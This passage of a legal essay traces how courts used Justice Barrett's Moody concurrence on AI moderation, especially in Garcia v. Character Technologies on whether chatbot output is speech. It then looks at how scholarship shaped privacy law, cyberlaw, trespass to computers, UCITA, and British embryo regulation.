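In June 2026 the Court extended this line of cases to geofence warrants, which require a company to identify phones that were near a certain place at a certain time. *Carpenter* had concerned days or months of records. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the issue in *Chatrie v. United States* was whether obtaining a few hours of data from a different kind of company was also a search. The Court held, by six votes to three, that it was. *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes Justice Elena Kagan's opinion as a reaffirmation of *Carpenter*, which by then was binding authority. The justices left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant in the case was valid, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional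 Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

### Justice Barrett's question about AI

A recent judicial hypothetical about AI reached a lower court much faster, in under eleven months. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms remove or rank users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, had brought facial challenges, which contest all or most of a law's applications rather than its effect on one party. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the laws' full range of applications.

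That was enough to decide the appeals, but the majority also explained that a platform expresses itself when it chooses what to show in a feed such as Facebook's, and that the First Amendment protects such choices. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that this discussion was unnecessary and quoted an earlier case: "Dictum settles nothing, even in the court that utters it". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson also thought the Court should not preview its views on an undeveloped record. In *AI + 1A*, a defence of free-speech protection for AI, Barthold (2026) concedes that the passage was not strictly necessary but points out that a majority joined it to steer the lower courts.

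Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in full and wrote a concurrence. She first considered people who decide to exclude certain posts and write an algorithm to find and delete them. The First Amendment protects that decision, she wrote, even if the algorithm does most of the deleting without human involvement, because it carries out a choice that people have made. She then supposed that a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and simply ask it to remove hateful content, leaving a large language model to work out what counts as hateful. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has still made an expressive choice in that case.

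Barrett did not answer the question, but she said that technology "may attenuate the connection" between removing posts and people's right to decide which ideas deserve expression, and that the facts of a given case might count for or against the platform. She also asked about feeds that show users whatever an algorithm predicts they will like, and about companies where managers abroad make the decisions.

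A contributor to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy complained that Barrett had discussed issues not present in the case. The description is fair, but she raised those issues to support her argument that a facial challenge forces a court to decide too much at once, not to propose a rule about AI. Her examples were good evidence for that argument because they raised questions that nobody could answer on the existing record.

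### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's teenage son Sewell killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. She sued Character Technologies, which ran the chatbot, and Google. The companies asked Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in central Florida, to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. Their argument relied on the users' right to receive speech rather than the companies' own right to publish it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls this an interesting choice.

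In her order of 21 May 2025, Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. She compared it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to argue on behalf of young male customers. But the users' rights would help the company only if the chatbot's output was speech, and she found that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. They had compared the chatbot to characters in video games and to people on social media. Courts protect both, but Conway wanted to know how the chatbot resembled them.

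Conway reasoned that speech has to be expressive, and she called Barrett's concurrence "instructive" on that point. She quoted its questions about feeds and AI moderation and wrote that the chatbot's output seemed closer to these examples than to the algorithm that carries out a human decision. She was therefore "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. Most of Garcia's claims went ahead.

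Conway plainly used Barrett's passage, which is the order's only authority for doubting that a person makes an expressive choice when a language model writes. She would probably have reached the same result without it, because she also relied on the weakness of the defendants' analogies and on the early stage of the case. She cited another Florida ruling in which a judge had refused to dismiss claims because there was no binding authority and the persuasive authority was divided. Garcia had also argued that speech requires an intention to express something, so the issue of human intent was before Conway anyway.

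### Moderation and generated text

Critics say that Conway applied the passage to the wrong kind of case. Writing for AEI, a think tank, the law scholar Clay Calvert points out that Barrett was discussing how platforms select and remove content that other people have written, whereas a chatbot writes new text. Calvert thinks *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 decision that protected video games, is a more natural guide, because chatbots, like video games, use characters and dialogue.

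The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a free-speech organisation, adds that Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that the First Amendment implications "might" be different. It also disputes Conway's comparison on the facts. Developers select the training material, reward some answers and discourage others, so FIRE argues that a chatbot resembles the kind of algorithm Barrett would protect, one that carries out human choices. EFF, a digital rights group, makes a related argument but also counts the choices of users, who write the prompts.

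The best reply is that the difference between moderation and generation strengthens Barrett's doubt. If owners may lose their claim to an expressive choice by letting a model decide whether to delete a post, they have an even weaker claim to sentences that the model writes in private conversations and that no employee has seen. When a model moderates a platform, each post at least has a human author. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, makes the underlying point in a brief without relying on moderation. It argues that language models produce text by statistical methods, with no human intent to express anything, and that courts should let the parties develop the facts before ruling.

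Barthold replies that nobody can say how much human choice is enough. The painter Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, yet the First Amendment protects his paintings. But Pollock could look at a canvas before he exhibited it, and nobody at Character Technologies read the chatbot's messages before Sewell did. FIRE's argument about training is stronger. Whether a developer's instructions shape a particular answer or only its general tone is a factual question, and Conway had no evidence on it when she ruled. That lack of evidence supports her refusal to decide, but not her remark that the output seemed closer to Barrett's doubtful examples.

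A more serious problem is that the passage concerns the rights of speakers, while the defendants had relied on the rights of listeners. Barthold's best example is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), where the Supreme Court sided with readers and struck down a law that made Americans ask for foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. Barrett herself wrote in her concurrence that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a listener's right to receive a text can't depend on whether its source has rights. *Lamont* does not settle the matter for chatbots, because people had written the propaganda. Still, Barrett asked whether a human had made a choice, while Conway also needed to know whether readers have a right to text that no human chose, which the concurrence does not address.

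Conway did not claim to have resolved it either. She treated the source as persuasive, not binding, and ruled only for one stage of one case. The more common criticism, that she turned a question into law, fits some of the later decisions better than hers.

### How later courts have used both

California passed a law that restricts the personalised feeds platforms can show children without a parent's consent. NetChoice challenged it, and the trial judge, Edward Davila, doubted that a feed is expressive if it responds only to how users behave. The majority in *Moody* had said in a footnote that it was not dealing with such feeds. Another AEI article says Davila took up the question that the footnote had left open, which Barrett had also raised.

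In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (September 2025), the Ninth Circuit largely upheld his decision and went a little further. The judges wrote that a feed which merely gives users the content they appear to want "probably is not expressive", and cited the footnote and Barrett's concurrence in support, though neither had said that. The footnote had set the question aside, and Barrett had said the implications might be different. The Ninth Circuit's statement was not a holding, but it gave a probable answer to a question that had been left open 14 months earlier.

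Barrett's remark that the analysis would be "fact intensive" affected the result more directly. NetChoice wanted to sue on behalf of its members, which it could do only if the court did not need evidence from each of them. It had explained in detail how only three of their platforms worked. The Ninth Circuit held that whether a feed is expressive depends on how each algorithm works, so the members would have to take part themselves. Barrett had made her remark to show why facial challenges are too broad, and had recommended narrower, as-applied challenges, which concern the law's effect on particular parties. The judges used the remark against an as-applied challenge. This extension is reasonable, since individual platforms can still sue, but the concurrence did not discuss it.

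NetChoice did win on another part of the law, which barred platforms from showing children how many "likes" a post had received. The court decided that point from its own recent precedent, without relying on Barrett. Barthold lists a North Carolina trial court's 2025 ruling in the state's case against TikTok as another example of judges treating Barrett's questions as conclusions.

Platforms welcomed the majority's unnecessary discussion in *Moody* as protection from state control, but some now face lawsuits partly because of it. Section 230, a federal statute of 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post but not for the platforms' own speech. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, reasoned that if a platform's selection of posts is its own expression under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech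 under Section 230, and the platform can be liable for it. Some Ninth Circuit judges took a similar view in *Doe v. Meta Platforms* in April 2026. *Moody* did not address Section 230, and Calvert (2026) argues in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* that this reasoning confuses a constitutional right with a separate statutory immunity.

Conway's order has had less opportunity to influence other courts. A trial court's ruling does not bind any other court, and no appeals court reviewed this one on the speech question. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, with support from FIRE, which warned that early rulings on a new technology tend to last. The case then settled. Midwestern Citizen's *When Chatbots Talk* reports that similar suits in New York, Colorado and Texas settled with it. The settlement spared the company the risk of a worse precedent, but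 it also ended the chance for the order's critics to have it overturned.

Other courts have not settled whether AI output is speech. Two days before Conway's order, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, where ChatGPT had falsely described a radio host as an embezzler. The judge applied ordinary defamation law, including a First Amendment rule on public figures, as though the output could defame someone. FIRE argues that this makes sense only if the output is speech. But the case could be decided without settling that question, and *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the judge did not reach it. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported that courts had still given no definitive guidance.

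The argument has since returned to federal court in a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from her suit. Her lawyers can cite Conway's order and Barrett's question, but the judge is free to reject both.

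## Scholarship written ahead of the cases: privacy and the early internet

A trial court took up Justice Barrett's question about AI moderation less than eleven months after she raised it. Acceptance took much longer for "The Right to Privacy", the best-known law review article in the United States. Fifteen years passed before a state's highest court adopted its conclusion.

Warren and Brandeis, both Boston lawyers, wrote *The Right to Privacy* (1890) in response to two recent changes. Instant photography let strangers take people's pictures without having them pose, and newspapers had made a business of gossip. They could already see what the technology could do. A lower court in New York had heard a dispute over portraits a few months earlier, and the two lawyers expected the question to come before other courts soon.

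No state's highest court had yet recognised a right to privacy, so Warren and Brandeis looked for one in older law, starting with unpublished writing. Judges would stop anyone from publishing another person's letters or diary, and usually explained this as protecting property. Warren and Brandeis thought property could not explain the results. If a man's diary records that he and his wife ate dinner apart one evening, nobody may publish the entry or even the fact it records, though the fact is not a literary work and has no market value.

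Other judges had relied on a broken promise or a breach of trust. These grounds worked when a customer had hired the photographer, but gave no remedy against a stranger who took a picture secretly. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the courts had really been protecting an "inviolate personality", and that "the law has no new principle to formulate" when it protects a person's face, sayings and home life in the same way.

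They were more cautious about where the right should stop. They wrote that it would be difficult to fix the exact line "in advance of experience", and borrowed most of their limits from the law of libel and of literary property. For example, the right would not cover matters of public interest, and it would end once a person had published the facts himself. But truth, which was a defence in libel, would not be one here, because the injury lay in the exposure.

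### From rejection to four torts

The New York Court of Appeals considered the argument in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902), where the facts suited it. A flour company and a box maker had distributed about 25,000 copies of Abigail Roberson's portrait without her consent, under the words "Flour of the Family". She sued for an injunction and $15,000 for her distress. Two lower courts let her case proceed, but the Court of Appeals dismissed it by four votes to three.

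Chief Judge Alton Parker noted that none of the great commentators on the law mentioned a right of privacy, and that nobody seemed to have asserted one before about 1890. That was the year Warren and Brandeis published their article, which claimed to describe existing law, so Parker used the date as evidence against their claim. He called the article "clever", mentioned a published reply to it, and reviewed the English precedents.

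Parker and Warren and Brandeis all drew on the same courtroom exchange, from an 1888 case about a photographer who had sold copies of a woman's portrait. The judge asked whether the photographer could have exhibited the picture if he had taken it "on the sly". The woman's lawyer answered that there would then be nothing to support a contract. Warren and Brandeis argued from such cases that contract law no longer gave enough protection against modern cameras. Parker thought the case showed only that the English court had enforced a contract.

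His treatment of *Prince Albert v. Strange*, about a catalogue of the royal family's private etchings, was less convincing. He summarised the first judge's opinion and found no hint of a separate right to privacy in it, but Warren and Brandeis's best quotation came from the Lord Chancellor on appeal, who said that "privacy is the right invaded".

Parker also feared absurd lawsuits, since a right to be let alone would cover spoken insults and remarks about someone's looks. He suggested that the legislature could instead forbid the use of a person's name or picture in advertising. The state did so in 1903 after a public outcry, according to Wikipedia's *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co* (2020). Law professor Daniel Solove writes in TeachPrivacy's *Legal Scholarship* that the legislature based this law on the article. The law looks closer to Parker's suggestion, because it covers commercial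 uses of a name or picture but not gossip. The article probably still mattered, since without it Roberson might have had no right to claim and Parker no reason to suggest a statute.

Georgia's highest court reached the opposite result in 1905, in a case about an insurance company that had used a photograph of Paolo Pavesich, an Atlanta artist, in an advertisement. Allen (2012), in *Natural Law, Slavery, and the Right to Privacy Tort*, identifies *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* as the first decision of a state high court to recognise invasion of privacy as a separate legal wrong. Judge Andrew Cobb, writing for a unanimous court, knew both Warren and Brandeis's article and the New York dissent. The article had raised the question of such a right, but Cobb supplied much of the justification for it. He opened with natural law and ended by comparing the invasion of privacy to enslavement,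 and neither argument comes from Warren and Brandeis.

As Solove points out, the article would have looked like a failure in 1900, because no court or legislature had adopted its theory. By 1903, there had been a court defeat and a narrow statute. Solove estimates that the whole process of adoption took about 50 years. The article's success also varies by state. In 2000, New York's highest court still relied on *Roberson* for the rule that the state has no right of privacy beyond its statute, so the argument about gossip, which had moved Warren and Brandeis to write, has never succeeded there.

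Even courts that accepted a right to privacy did not always set its limits where Warren and Brandeis had. William James Sidis, a former child prodigy who had withdrawn from public life, sued *The New Yorker* over a 1937 profile. In 1940, a federal appeals court conceded that the magazine had invaded his privacy by their standards, but ruled against him because of the public's interest in news.

In 1960 William Prosser, dean of the law school at Berkeley, sorted more than 300 privacy cases into four wrongs: intruding on someone's seclusion, publicising private facts, putting a person in a false light, and using their name or likeness for gain. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted his scheme in 1977 in its Restatement of Torts, a summary of the common law that courts often follow. Prosser wrote after the courts had ruled, so he had to guess far less than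 Warren and Brandeis. But his scheme gave later judges four categories where the 1890 article had offered one principle, and, as the category thesis predicts, a claimant whose complaint fits none of them has a harder case.

### Three theories of cyberspace

In the 1990s the internet set off a similar burst of writing, some of it about whether the subject needed its own law. David Johnson and David Post argued in "Law and Borders" (1996) that it did. Territorial law makes sense, they wrote, because borders roughly mark where a government has power, where an act has its effects, and whose consent makes a law legitimate, and because they give people notice that the rules change. Online, a message crosses borders without its sender noticing and has effects everywhere at once. They proposed treating cyberspace as a distinct place. The people who ran and used its networks would develop its rules,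 and territorial governments would defer to those rules unless their own vital interests were at stake.

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, took the opposite view in "Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse", published the same year. Courts decide many cases about selling horses, racing them and being kicked by them, but a course on "the law of the horse" would miss the principles of contract and tort that connect those cases with everything else. Easterbrook thought the same of cyberlaw, and advised lawyers to get the general rules right and then apply them to computer networks. He also recommended creating clear property rights where none existed and letting people bargain.

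Lawrence Lessig answered him in 1999 in "The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach". Lessig argued that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the way the world is built. A child in a shop has trouble hiding his age. On the early internet, website operators could not tell whether a visitor was a child, because the software did not carry that information. What a law can achieve therefore depends on software design, or code, and a legislature can also change behaviour by requiring different code. Lessig thought that general courses in tort or contract would miss this.

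### How the theories fared in court

Courts gave Johnson and Post little support on jurisdiction. In *Zippo Manufacturing v. Zippo Dot Com* (1997), a Pennsylvania federal court let a local lighter maker sue a Californian news service there because the service's roughly 3,000 Pennsylvania subscribers gave it enough contact with the state. The judge introduced a scale running from passive websites to those that do business with residents, but he presented it as an application of settled rules about contacts with a state. Five years later, in *Dow Jones v Gutnick*, the High Court of Australia let a Melbourne businessman sue at home over an article stored on servers in New Jersey, because readers had downloaded it in Victoria.

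A French case fits Lessig's theory better. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said this was technically impossible, but experts told the court that the company could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and about 90% if it also asked people to state their nationality. Software could therefore restore much of the border that was missing from the network Johnson and Post had described.

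In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down most of a federal ban on making indecent material available to minors online. The majority called cyberspace a unique medium with no particular location, a description that resembles Johnson and Post's, but then applied the ordinary First Amendment test for laws that restrict speech by its content. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, in a partial dissent, cited a 1996 article by Lessig to show that people can build barriers in cyberspace and check identity at them. She thought the technology was not yet widespread enough to save the whole law. Her opinion did not control the outcome, but her reason for treating the problem as temporary came from the article. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify their visitors' ages.

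On liability, judges applied general legal rules, as Easterbrook recommended. In 1991 a New York federal court compared the online service CompuServe to a bookshop and held that it was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it had no reason to know about. In 1995 a New York state judge compared a rival service, Prodigy, to a newspaper because it removed offensive posts. Both analogies came from ordinary defamation law, but together they penalised a company for moderating. Congress overruled the Prodigy decision the next year through Section 230, which applies only to the internet. Easterbrook described the courts' method accurately, but the general rules did not last in this area.

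None of these rulings required a court to accept one scholar's whole theory. A dispute over spam and web scraping is a better place to look for influence, because scholars made specific proposals about one doctrine while the cases were reaching the courts.

### Trespass by computer

Trespass to chattels is the legal wrong of interfering with someone's movable property without taking or destroying it. In Madisonian's *Against Cyberproperty* (2008), the standard example is a car. The owner can sue someone for denting it but not for touching it, because American law has required actual damage. A landowner, by contrast, can get a court order against an intruder who does no harm.

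A California appeals court applied trespass to chattels to a computerised network in *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996). Two teenagers had used a program to guess access codes for a small long-distance telephone company. The program made about 1,300 calls in seven hours and kept paying customers off the network. The trial judge had called this conversion, a more serious wrong. Prosser's treatise on torts warned against abandoning the rule that conversion requires something tangible, so the appeal judges chose trespass to chattels instead, although the company had not pleaded it. The old treatise thus helped to select the doctrine for the internet cases that followed.

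Also in 1996, the law professor Trotter Hardy proposed trespass as a way for website owners to keep out unwanted visitors. The title of his article, *The Ancient Doctrine of Trespass to Web Sites* (Hardy 1996), emphasizes the doctrine's age. A condensed version appeared in 1997 as "Get Off My Site", according to a list of publications at William & Mary Law School.

The first big spam ruling came in February 1997. Cyber Promotions had sent bulk advertising to CompuServe's subscribers, and disguised where its messages came from after CompuServe tried to block them. CompuServe received about 9,970 complaints about junk email in one month. In *CompuServe Incorporated v. Cyber Promotions, Inc* (1997), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio found that Cyber Promotions had likely committed trespass and ordered it to stop.

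Judge James Graham had to explain how the requirement of damage was met when the messages had broken nothing. Cyber Promotions cited a New Hampshire case in which a girl who pulled a dog's ears had committed no trespass because the dog was unhurt. Graham relied on the Restatement, which also allows a claim if the chattel loses value or if the interference harms something else in which the owner has a legal interest. The mailings used disk space and processing power that CompuServe needed for its customers, so the equipment was worth less to it. Graham also counted the loss of customers' goodwill as a harm, which critics later attacked.

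Graham did cite Hardy's 1994 article, but for its remark that advertisements were uncommon on the internet, which he said was no longer true by 1997. For the law of trespass he used the Restatement, the Prosser treatise and *Thrifty-Tel*. Graham also wrote that companies should exhaust reasonable technical self-help before going to court. Hardy's article had favoured self-help for many online disputes, so it may have influenced this passage, but the Restatement is enough to explain it, because Graham had just quoted it on an owner's privilege to protect a chattel with reasonable force.

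Three years later eBay used the same tort against Bidder's Edge, a site that compared auctions by copying eBay's listings with automated programs. The programs made about 100,000 requests a day, between 1% and 2% of eBay's load. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted an injunction in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000). eBay compared the programs to an army of 100,000 robots checking prices in a competitor's store. Judge Ronald Whyte was not persuaded, because these robots would be invisible and make up fewer than two in every hundred visitors. He based the injunction on the risk that other companies would do the same and overload the system.

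Whyte also compared eBay to an auction house that reserves its seats for bidders, and wrote that the law recognises no right to use even a small part of someone else's computer capacity. This came close to treating a website as land, the result an article on trespass to websites might argue for. Yet the body of his opinion cites no law review article. He relied on *Thrifty-Tel*, *CompuServe* and the Restatement, and eBay's lawyers had suggested the comparison to a shop. Hardy's proposal appeared before both rulings and agreed with them, but the opinions suggest that the courts reached the same result independently.

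### *Intel v. Hamidi*

According to Bellia's *Defending Cyberproperty* (2004), courts of the late 1990s and early 2000s upheld network owners' claims under several doctrines, while the great majority of legal scholarship opposed them. Dan Burk, an early critic, argued in "The Trouble with Trespass" (2000) that judges had loosened the link between trespass and harm to the computer itself.

Kourosh Hamidi's case suited the critics better than a spammer's would have. Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails over 21 months to as many as 35,000 staff addresses, criticising the company's employment practices. He removed anyone who asked from his mailing list. The emails did not slow Intel's computers, but employees spent time reading and discussing them, and technical staff spent time trying to block them. Two California courts ruled for Intel. EFF, an interested organisation, then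 brought Burk's article to the attention of the state's Supreme Court in a letter. The letter cited his criticism that *Thrifty-Tel* had relied on cases about land without addressing how land differs from personal property.

The Supreme Court of California reversed in *Intel Corporation v. Hamidi* in June 2003, by four votes to three according to Samson's *Intel Corp. v. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi*. Justice Kathryn Werdegar held that an email is not a trespass to a computer if it neither damages the computer nor impairs its functioning. She read the spam and scraping rulings as all involving some actual or threatened burden on the machines, so she could distinguish them without saying they were wrong.

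She quoted Burk three times. He had written that *CompuServe*'s reasoning about goodwill left courts free to look for "impairment". He had also named the theory Intel would need, "impairment by content", in which a message harms the computer because of its content, and pointed out that employees are not chattels, so their lost time is not damage to a chattel.

The quotations sharpened the opinion, but the judgment does not depend on them. Werdegar took the requirement of harm from earlier California cases, the Restatement and Prosser's treatise. She also quoted at length from Justice Daniel Kolkey's dissent in the court below, where he had already said that the distraction of reading an unwelcome message is not the injury this tort covers. Burk mainly influenced how she answered Intel's arguments. A lawyer could still find that valuable, because a label such as "impairment by content" makes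 a weak theory easier to recognise the next time someone pleads it.

The larger theories appear in the second half of the opinion, where Werdegar considered whether to change the law. Richard Epstein, writing for industry groups, wanted courts to protect servers as they protect land. He predicted that owners would still let in most traffic because they benefit from it, and would negotiate licences for the rest. Mark Lemley, writing for a group of professors, replied that hundreds of millions of users would then need permission from everyone they wrote to and from the owner of every server in between. Dan Hunter gave the example of a university that bans jokes from its email system, which would make emailing a cartoon a trespass. Werdegar also quoted Lessig, who argued that the network loses value for everyone if connections between machines must be negotiated first.

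The scholars' disagreement was one of Werdegar's reasons for leaving the law unchanged and letting the legislature decide, although she said that she was describing this debate "only to note its existence and contours". She wrote that the arguments left the court highly doubtful about the proposed rule, and that adopting it amid unresolved controversy would be rash. Most of the reasoning in this half of the opinion depends on the academic writing and the briefs, but no single scholar had persuaded the court to adopt a theory.

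Werdegar was sceptical of the idea that the internet is a place. Epstein's argument relied partly on words like "cyberspace" and "address", and she replied that people also call it the Net, which suggests a fisherman's personal property rather than land. She treated computers as personal property, like telephones and fax machines. Her opinion does not mention Johnson and Post, who had pictured the internet as a separate space to argue for freedom from territorial governments. By then, companies were using a similar picture to claim a landowner's power to exclude. Werdegar followed Easterbrook's method by asking what the old tort required, but she declined to create the sort of new property right he had recommended.

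*Hamidi* settled the point only for California. Five years later, Madisonian still complained that state and federal courts had in effect waived the damage requirement for computer networks. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit found in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* that scraping public web pages probably does not break the federal anti-hacking law, but said that victims of scraping might still sue for trespass to chattels.

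### A model statute that failed

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) was a much more ambitious piece of advance work, intended as a single code for contracts about software, databases and other digital information. The project began as a new part of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law behind most American sales law, with law professor Raymond Nimmer as its main drafter. The American Law Institute was a partner in the project with a national conference of state-appointed lawyers that writes model statutes, but withdrew in 1999. The conference approved the text alone that summer and offered it to the states.

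Only Virginia and Maryland enacted the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA). Consumer groups, libraries, state attorneys general and many law professors thought it favoured software sellers, partly because it would enforce terms that buyers could read only after paying. Several other states, including Iowa and North Carolina, passed laws to protect their residents from contracts that made UCITA the governing law. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which had drafted the act, stopped promoting it in 2003.

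Courts had meanwhile dealt with one of the new code's main questions without it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a buyer had ignored the licence that came inside a box of software. An early draft of the code would have made such licences valid, and the trial judge took this as evidence that existing law did not. On appeal Easterbrook, now writing as a judge, rejected that inference because people may propose new wording to make a current rule clearer. He upheld the licence under ordinary contract law.

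The Washington Supreme Court cited UCITA in a 2000 ruling, although the state never enacted it. A construction company had sued Timberline Software after a faulty program produced a bid that was about $1.95 million too low, and the court enforced the licence's limit on damages. It relied mainly on *ProCD* and a similar case, and cited UCITA to support the idea that parties can form a contract in stages. The result would almost certainly have been the same without UCITA. Easterbrook's ruling in *ProCD* may have weakened the case for the statute, since sellers had less need of a controversial code once courts were enforcing their licences.

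### Old doctrine, new facts

Judges in these disputes rarely adopted a new theory of the field. They had to answer narrower questions, such as whether a slowed server counts as damaged, and they looked for answers in cases and treatises that their colleagues already accepted. Scholarship on existing doctrine was easier for them to use. Burk could help the California court because he wrote about the elements of a tort it was already applying, whereas a judge who accepted Johnson and Post's argument would have had to give up part of her own court's authority.

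The same feature makes the influence of such work hard to prove. An article that stays close to old law often recommends what a competent judge would have done anyway, as Hardy's probably did. Lessig's writing is a partial exception, but O'Connor and Werdegar each took a specific point from him about how the internet works and did not use the rest of his theory.

Warren and Brandeis achieved more than any of the internet scholars by presenting a new right as an old one. Parker recognised this in 1902, and he was correct that no court had upheld the right they described. Their method still helped later judges, because a judge who wanted to find for a claimant could say that she was extending the cases on letters and portraits. Copying their method is risky, since even their article's success depended on a lost case, a public outcry and a sympathetic court in another state.

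## Ethics commissions and the courts in reproductive medicine and genetics

Warren and Brandeis told judges that the law already protected privacy. Ethics commissions seldom make that kind of claim. They consider what people should be free to do and may leave others to turn their conclusions into rules, whereas law reform bodies examine what the law is and how it should change, and often draft a bill. Courts can find an ethics commission's conclusions hard to use, because a judge who agrees that a practice is wrong still needs a legal ground for stopping it.

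### The Warnock report

The first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which egg and sperm are combined in a laboratory dish, was born in 1978. In July 1982 the British government asked a committee to consider what policies should govern the new techniques. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired it, and the other 15 members included doctors, social workers, a theologian and a part-time judge. The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), known as the Warnock report, set out their work.

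The committee thought a procedure with large benefits might still be unacceptable, so weighing benefits against harms could not settle its questions. It held that people wanted "some barriers that are not to be crossed", and that the law should set the minimum a society can tolerate, leaving individuals free to follow stricter rules. But it also saw "real dangers in the law intervening too fast" where the public had not agreed, so it kept its proposals general and asked for a new licensing authority to handle much of the detail.

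On embryo research, the committee asked how people ought to treat an embryo rather than when life or personhood begins, because it thought questions of the second kind mix fact with moral judgement. It concluded that the embryo deserves some legal protection but that scientists may use it under licence for a limited time. The time limit was hard to choose because development is continuous and no single biological stage marks the point at which research should stop. A strict utilitarian might allow research until the embryo can feel pain. The neural tube begins to close at 22 or 23 days, and the most cautious version of this view set the limit a few days earlier. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days and the British Medical Association 14.

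The committee chose a limit of 14 days. At about day 15, a heap of cells called the primitive streak appears. This is the last point at which an embryo can become identical twins, so the committee treated it as the start of individual development. The committee also said it wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety. Seven of the 16 members dissented on research. Three opposed all use of embryos for research, and another four opposed creating embryos specially for it.

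Parliament could easily have banned embryo research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would in effect have done so, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990 the government offered MPs a choice between a ban and licensed research for up to 14 days, and they chose research by 364 to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids keeping an embryo once the primitive streak has appeared, and treats this as having happened by 14 days at the latest. The Act also set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator that the committee had called its most urgent proposal. The *Select Committee on Science and Technology Fifth Report* describes the HFEA as the first body of its type in the world.

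Judges have had almost nothing to decide about the 14-day limit. The lawsuits came from parts of the Act that used words instead of numbers. A number needs little interpretation, and for a quarter of a century no one could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory long enough to reach the limit. Laboratories first kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days in 2016. Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the HFEA called for a longer limit in 2024, but only Parliament can grant it.

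### A cloning method the Act did not describe

The Warnock report devoted one paragraph to what it called nucleus substitution, which meant replacing the nucleus of a fertilised human egg with one from an adult's cell. This might produce a "carbon copy" of the adult. The 1990 Act banned a very similar procedure, replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell.

The researchers who cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 instead removed the nucleus from an unfertilised egg, inserted one from an adult cell, and started development with an electric pulse. Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning* points out that the ban did not strictly cover this, because the egg that receives the nucleus is not an embryo. The Act's definition of an embryo, "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", did not seem to cover the product either, since no fertilisation takes place. On a literal reading,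 anyone in Britain could make cloned human embryos without a licence.

Government lawyers had foreseen the problem and advised that courts would look to the Act's purpose instead of its literal words, a minister said in a debate recorded in Hansard (2001). The Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed embryo research, tested this advice by arguing that the Act did not protect cloned embryos. If the Alliance won, Parliament would have to legislate again. The High Court agreed with the Alliance on 15 November 2001, and 19 days later an emergency Act made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the ruling in January 2002, according to Hansard (2002), and the case went on to the House of Lords.

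The Lords upheld that reversal in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). Lord Bingham began by explaining that a court must give effect to what Parliament meant, and that studying a few difficult words in isolation can defeat that meaning. He therefore read the definition as part of the whole statute, and the statute "in the historical context of the situation which led to its enactment", which included the arrival of IVF and the work of the Warnock committee.

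He then reasoned that old words can apply to new inventions because their meaning stays the same, while the things they describe may change. In Bingham's example, an Act about dogs can never cover cats, but it can cover an animal that people came to regard as a dog only after the Act was passed. Another judge had held in the 1970s that a tape recording was a "document", because both carry information.

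Bingham used a test from a 1981 dispute about nurses and abortion to decide whether the existing statute covered the new technique. A court may apply a statute to new facts if they are of the same kind as the facts Parliament was dealing with, or if the statute has a clear purpose that the court can fulfil only by doing so. It may not guess what Parliament would have done. Cloned embryos met the test because they are living human embryos outside the body, much like those from IVF, and Parliament had not wanted anyone to create or use such embryos without control. Bingham read "where fertilisation is complete" as describing when protection begins, not which embryos are protected.

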